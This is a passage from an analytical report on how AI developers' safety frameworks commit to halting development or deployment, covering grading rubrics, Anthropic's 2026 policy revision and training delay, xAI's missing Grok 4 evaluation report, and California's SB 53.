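| Empowerment | 2 | Can the safety team act without interference from the product team? |
| Transparency | 3 | Would two readers agree on what the company has promised? |
| External scrutiny | 2 | Do outsiders audit whether the company followed the clause? |

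The seven tests of wording fall mostly under transparency. Clear commitments matter in the rubric because two people can read an imprecise policy and disagree about what the developer must do. The words "sufficiently" and "restricted" cause this problem.

Graders using the rubric would judge feasibility by asking whether the science needed to meet the commitment exists, whether that science will exist in time, and whether anyone has done it before. If the safeguards are years away, a firm halt clause commits the company to stopping for years, and the company is then much more likely to amend the clause than to obey it. SaferAI would still give the clause a high mark, but a grader using the rubric could mark it down as unrealistic.

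Compliance and empowerment concern the people who would have to carry out the halt. Suppose the chatbot company pays bonuses for launching on time, and the engineer who runs the filter test reports to the head of product. Even if the policy uses the word "will", the engineer has a reason to record the test as inconclusive. The rubric recommends rewards for compliance, penalties for violations, and oversight by people who don't implement the policy.

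"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" advises against giving a policy a single overall grade. It argues that a policy with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even with an A for everything else. For anyone who wants one number, it suggests multiplying the scores for three groups of criteria: effectiveness (credibility and robustness), adherence (feasibility, compliance and empowerment) and assurance (transparency and external scrutiny).

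Multiplying can reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.1 for adherence and 0.8 for assurance, while another scores 0.5 for each:

| | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent text, poor adherence | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| Mediocre throughout | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The average favours the well-written policy that the company probably won't follow, and the product favours the other. The product is the better guide for halting, since a clause has no effect if the company ignores it. (The formula also gives each group a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking. They multiply every policy's score by the same amount, so a grader who wanted adherence to count for more would have to use exponents.)

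The rubric offers three ways to collect grades: a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study in which experts discuss their grades and may revise them, and an audit. Only the audit is likely to reveal a halt that should have happened and didn't, because auditors can see confidential test results and interview staff. But an audit needs the company's full cooperation, and what it can reveal depends on its scope. Stelling and colleagues note that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the right people had approved an interim safeguard, but not that the safeguard worked.

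Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among proposals that were not applied in the paper that introduced them. The rubric also has no sample commitments, so a company with a D for robustness would learn that its halt clause is fragile but not how to rewrite it. SaferAI's individual suggestions are more useful for rewriting the clause.

### The case for discretion

Companies have reasons besides commercial convenience to avoid rigid halt clauses. Tests for dangerous abilities are new, and a company that sets a numerical threshold today may later find that the test measures the wrong thing. The threshold could then force it to stop work on a harmless model or, worse, allow it to release a dangerous one. Microsoft gives this reason for describing its thresholds in words, which it says offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

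Rigid commitments may also distort the assessments they depend on. Stelling and colleagues attribute this argument to an essay by Karnofsky on version 3 of Anthropic's policy. This is probably because, if one test result automatically stops a project worth billions of dollars, everyone involved has a reason to choose an easier test or interpret a borderline result generously. Staff may be more honest about a worrying result if reporting it doesn't trigger a shutdown.

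How persuasive this is depends on the purpose of the policy. Stelling and colleagues distinguish policies that help a company learn to manage risk from policies that let outsiders hold it to account. Discretion suits the first purpose, which they think current policies serve better than the second. But the European Code of Practice and California's law increasingly treat the policies as a way to hold companies to account, and terms like "may" and "as appropriate" are of little use for that.

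A company can make a firm halt commitment and still use judgement to decide when it applies. Microsoft and G42 use judgement to decide whether a risk is too high or a safeguard too weak, but they say they will stop once they decide that it is. xAI, by contrast, sets numerical criteria for deployment but keeps shutdown optional. Microsoft and G42's approach is better while the tests are poor, because they can improve their assessments without weakening the commitment. However, it shifts commercial pressure onto the assessment, so it works only if the company publishes its reasons or lets outsiders check them.

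Scientific uncertainty can also be a reason to stop. OpenAI doesn't yet know what safeguards a model at its critical level would need, and it promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified them. G42 faces the same uncertainty but has left the measures for its highest safeguard levels "to be defined" when its models become capable enough to need the level below. OpenAI's restart condition is weak, but the company has at least committed to stop while it works out the safeguards.

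## Do the ratings track what companies later write and do?

The ratings are a poor guide to what companies later write and do, as Anthropic's record in 2026 shows. In February the company withdrew its promise to pause training unilaterally, but METR's latest catalogue and SaferAI's published study still list that promise. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model, apparently without being obliged to.

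### What Anthropic removed in version 3

The magazine PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its safety procedures. By version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, this had become a set procedure that could end in a pause until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains neither promise. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it used to commit to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, a commitment it has now dropped.

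Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk from a model is contained, though it still uses the AI Safety Levels as names for protections already in place. SaferAI had criticised Anthropic for leaving ASL-4 undefined. That gap disappeared when Anthropic dropped the level, but outsiders can check a list of controls more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

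The new policy has four capability thresholds, with two sets of measures for each. One set is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other set is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone.

If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but it doesn't guarantee this or promise to withhold the model or stop training if it falls short.

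Anthropic also added two kinds of regular publication. One of these, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. They could still order a halt, but they would base it on their judgement at the time rather than a rule set in advance.

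The other publication is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Such goals can still produce results. Anthropic aimed, by 1 January 2027, to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting the goal doesn't oblige it to hold back a model when it finds a weakness in a filter.

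### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 does contain promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
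| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with such a model, or close to one, is careless | No promise to delay |

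(Anthropic does not list the last situation, but neither promise to delay covers it.)

Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its rivals have already taken similar precautions. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither condition is met, so Anthropic may go ahead.

Version 2.2 also made an exception for careless competitors, but Anthropic had to stop by default unless it decided to lower its required safeguards. Under version 3.0, it may continue unless it has strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in, and missing information now favours continuing instead of stopping.

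The halt commitment in version 3.0 is therefore conditional, even though the verb is "will". METR would probably still list Anthropic for both kinds of halt, because the appendix contains the words "We will delay AI development and deployment". The new text should do much worse on SaferAI's checklist, which requires a pause whenever safeguards fall short of any threshold.

It also seems to fall short of the halt commitment that Anthropic accepted at Seoul, which has no exception for careless rivals.

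### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

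Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become a burden. That may be more honest than keeping a clause it would not follow, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next promise.

A second reason concerns honesty about test results. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

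Later events fit this argument fairly well. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In November, under the new policy, it told investors that it had met a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones. A company facing an automatic pause would have had a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence. But the two thresholds were not identical, and Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in between, so the new policy may not explain why the company reached a different conclusion.

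In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold, a factor of 2. Zinner writes that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If a compulsory pause had depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, the company's analysts would have been under great pressure to find a reason for a figure below 2.

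This is a good argument against tying a halt to one imprecise measurement, but a weaker one for dropping the halt. Anthropic could have let outside evaluators decide whether it had reached the threshold, or it could have acted at a factor of 1.5.

### Reactions to the change

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

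Anthropic did not break its own rules in the narrow sense, because it had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions allowed it to relax key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The critics' complaint is stronger if a commitment is meant to restrain a company when its preferences change. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy partly by the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until protections improved. Anthropic's new industry recommendations describe such conditions, but the company itself may continue when they hold. METR also warned in 2023 that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough to contain the risks, and expected them to be only a first step.

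In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change. SaferAI's study only notes the change and leaves Anthropic's score for halting at 50%.

Most of the published verdicts on Anthropic therefore describe its policy as it stood before version 3:

| Comparison | Verdict on Anthropic | Policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker, February 2025 | B-, the highest grade | 2.0 |
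| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% overall, the highest score | 2.2 |
| METR's catalogue, December 2025 | Listed for both kinds of halt | 2.2 |
| SaferAI's study, revised March 2026 | 50% for halting | 2.2 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | B- for its safety policy | 3.2, which 3.3 replaced on 26 May 2026 |

Readers could have predicted the change from the text of version 2.2. It already contained the clause on careless competitors, and Anthropic could amend the policy without outside approval. SaferAI cites neither feature among its reasons for the halting mark. A grader who wants to predict whether a clause will last should probably weigh both heavily.

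### Revisions at other companies

In 2025, SaferAI's marks for halting often moved in a different direction from the policies. xAI's mark rose from 10% in July to 50% in the study, although its August policy had weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. The two changes concern different clauses, so they do not strictly conflict, but the halting clause behind the higher mark is also optional, since it uses the word "may".

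Google DeepMind's mark stayed at 10% after its 2025 revision added the comparison with other companies' models. The mark was already so low that even a serious weakening could hardly have lowered it. Meta's mark fell 40 points over the same period, although the company apparently did not change the wording of its clause.

Google DeepMind and Meta issued new policies in April 2026. METR's catalogue and SaferAI's study predate them, so the AI Safety Index's criticism of the two companies' pause commitments lacks the clause-by-clause evidence available for older versions. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 policy when the index's staff stopped gathering evidence in June.

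Anthropic has continued to revise version 3, and some of the revisions make the company more accountable. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified, in version 3.1, that it can pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require a pause. The company said this had always been true. The clarification commits Anthropic to nothing, since any company may pause if it likes, but it became relevant in November.

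### Where documents and conduct diverge

In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation report it had promised, and did not publish a model card until the following month. A grader who reads only safety policies would credit xAI for promising to report its test results, and would have no reason to withdraw that credit when the report did not appear. In SaferAI's study, published five months after the release, xAI's score for halting went up.

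Without an evaluation report for Grok 4, nobody outside xAI could tell at the time whether the model had reached any of the company's thresholds. It may have been well below all of them, so the case does not show that xAI ignored a halt commitment. But a company that skips its evaluation report can break such a commitment without outsiders knowing.

Ratings based on policy text can also make a company's conduct look worse than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of cases in which it had not fully followed its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of the tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months. A grader comparing only the old and new policies would see a looser deadline and miss that Anthropic had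 checked its own compliance and published the failures, which is a good sign even if the longer interval suited the company.

### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

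*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the delay in training as an experiment with new speed limits. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had therefore begun a deployment halt and a partial development halt at the same time, nine months after giving up its promise to pause.

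The six-week development halt was partial because research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the halt postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If researchers keep finding better methods during the halt, the next training run can start from a better position and recover most of the lost time.

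Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering how much of its lead a company would lose, while Lifland was estimating how much the delay would postpone dangerous AI. A company can lose a noticeable part of its lead while hardly postponing dangerous AI, particularly if its competitors carry on. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the stated purpose of the delay. If Anthropic used the time to protect its weights from theft, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days of slower progress.

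Outsiders also had trouble telling whether Anthropic had given anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have employee-like access. They could provide better evidence because they could see the training schedule from before the announcement.

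### Did version 3 require the delay?

Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require a pause. The most plausible trigger was the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met. Its own plan for that threshold does not include a pause. The plan consists of security research, recording and analysing its AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards, and published reports. The industry recommendations are stricter, but Zinner found that in November the policy still said Anthropic could not commit to following them unilaterally.

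The promises in the appendix do not seem to apply either. If American companies are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model. For the other promise to apply, Anthropic would have needed strong evidence that all its close competitors had their risks under control. Probably no one had such evidence, and Amodei was asking Congress for laws to make companies assess their risks and submit to outside testing.

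He presented the company's measures as voluntary, unilateral first steps that he hoped to formalise over time. In the passage on the delay, he referred to a higher standard that Anthropic had "recently decided" on, and didn't mention a threshold or clause in its policy. The decision still followed the if-then structure of a halt commitment, since Anthropic set a standard, found that it fell short, and postponed training. But unlike with a published commitment, nobody outside the company knew the standard in advance.

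The delay surprised Mowshowitz (2026), who a month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. That was a fair reading of the prospectus. But Amodei had already argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the improvement of their models, so the essay was a better guide to what Anthropic would do than its prospectus or its safety policy.

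### Judgment or promises?

These events may show that commitments matter less than the judgment of the people in charge. Anthropic stopped without having promised to, and xAI released Grok 4 despite its promise to report its evaluations. If that pattern is typical, graders should spend less time on the wording of commitments and more on who runs the company, how good its security is and whether its staff can object. AI Lab Watch came closest to this approach because it scored what companies were doing. A company can also use its discretion to halt in response to a danger that nobody foresaw when the policy was written.

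Two cases are weak evidence for this, though. Anthropic's halt was also modest, and Anthropic chose its timing and length. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development in general infeasible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. A rule is most useful when stopping would be very expensive and executives would prefer not to, and we can infer little from the November delay about what Anthropic would do then.

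Others would conclude that nobody can rely on a pause that a company has not pledged. Anthropic gave a minimum length for the delay but didn't tie it to any published test that the new security or alignment must pass. If a competitor released a much better model in mid-December, Anthropic could start training early without breaching its safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The IPO adds to the pressure. Sharma (2026) urges investors in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

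Lifland's figures support this more sceptical view. Alongside the delay, Anthropic said that it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The two-week wait would achieve more than a six-week delay because it would apply to every model. But most of this benefit depends on Anthropic continuing the wait, which it has adopted only as an experiment and has not committed to keeping.

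The sceptics have the better case about what the ratings are for. Outsiders should be able to use the mark for a halt commitment to judge what they can count on, and they could not have counted on the November delay. Raising Anthropic's mark for the delay would treat a good decision as a promise to repeat it. A separate record of conduct would be more useful, and could list the delay, the missing Grok 4 report and the date of each policy change beside the marks for wording.

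### What California's law changes

Until recently, a company that ignored its own halt clause risked only embarrassment. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a breach can now lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for the biggest companies. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand. A formal finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially if the company was trying to sell shares.

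The law can only hold a company to what it wrote. Under a clause like the one in version 2.2, an investigator could compare the date Anthropic met its security standard with the dates it trained comparable models. To show a breach of the promise to delay while in the lead, the investigator would have to prove what Anthropic believed about its competitors. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down, so an investigator would have no commitment to check.

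The law may not apply to the text that outside analysts grade. METR and SaferAI judged Anthropic's halt commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a footnote to version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic says it deals with the requirements of laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A halt promised only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore be harder to enforce than one in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.
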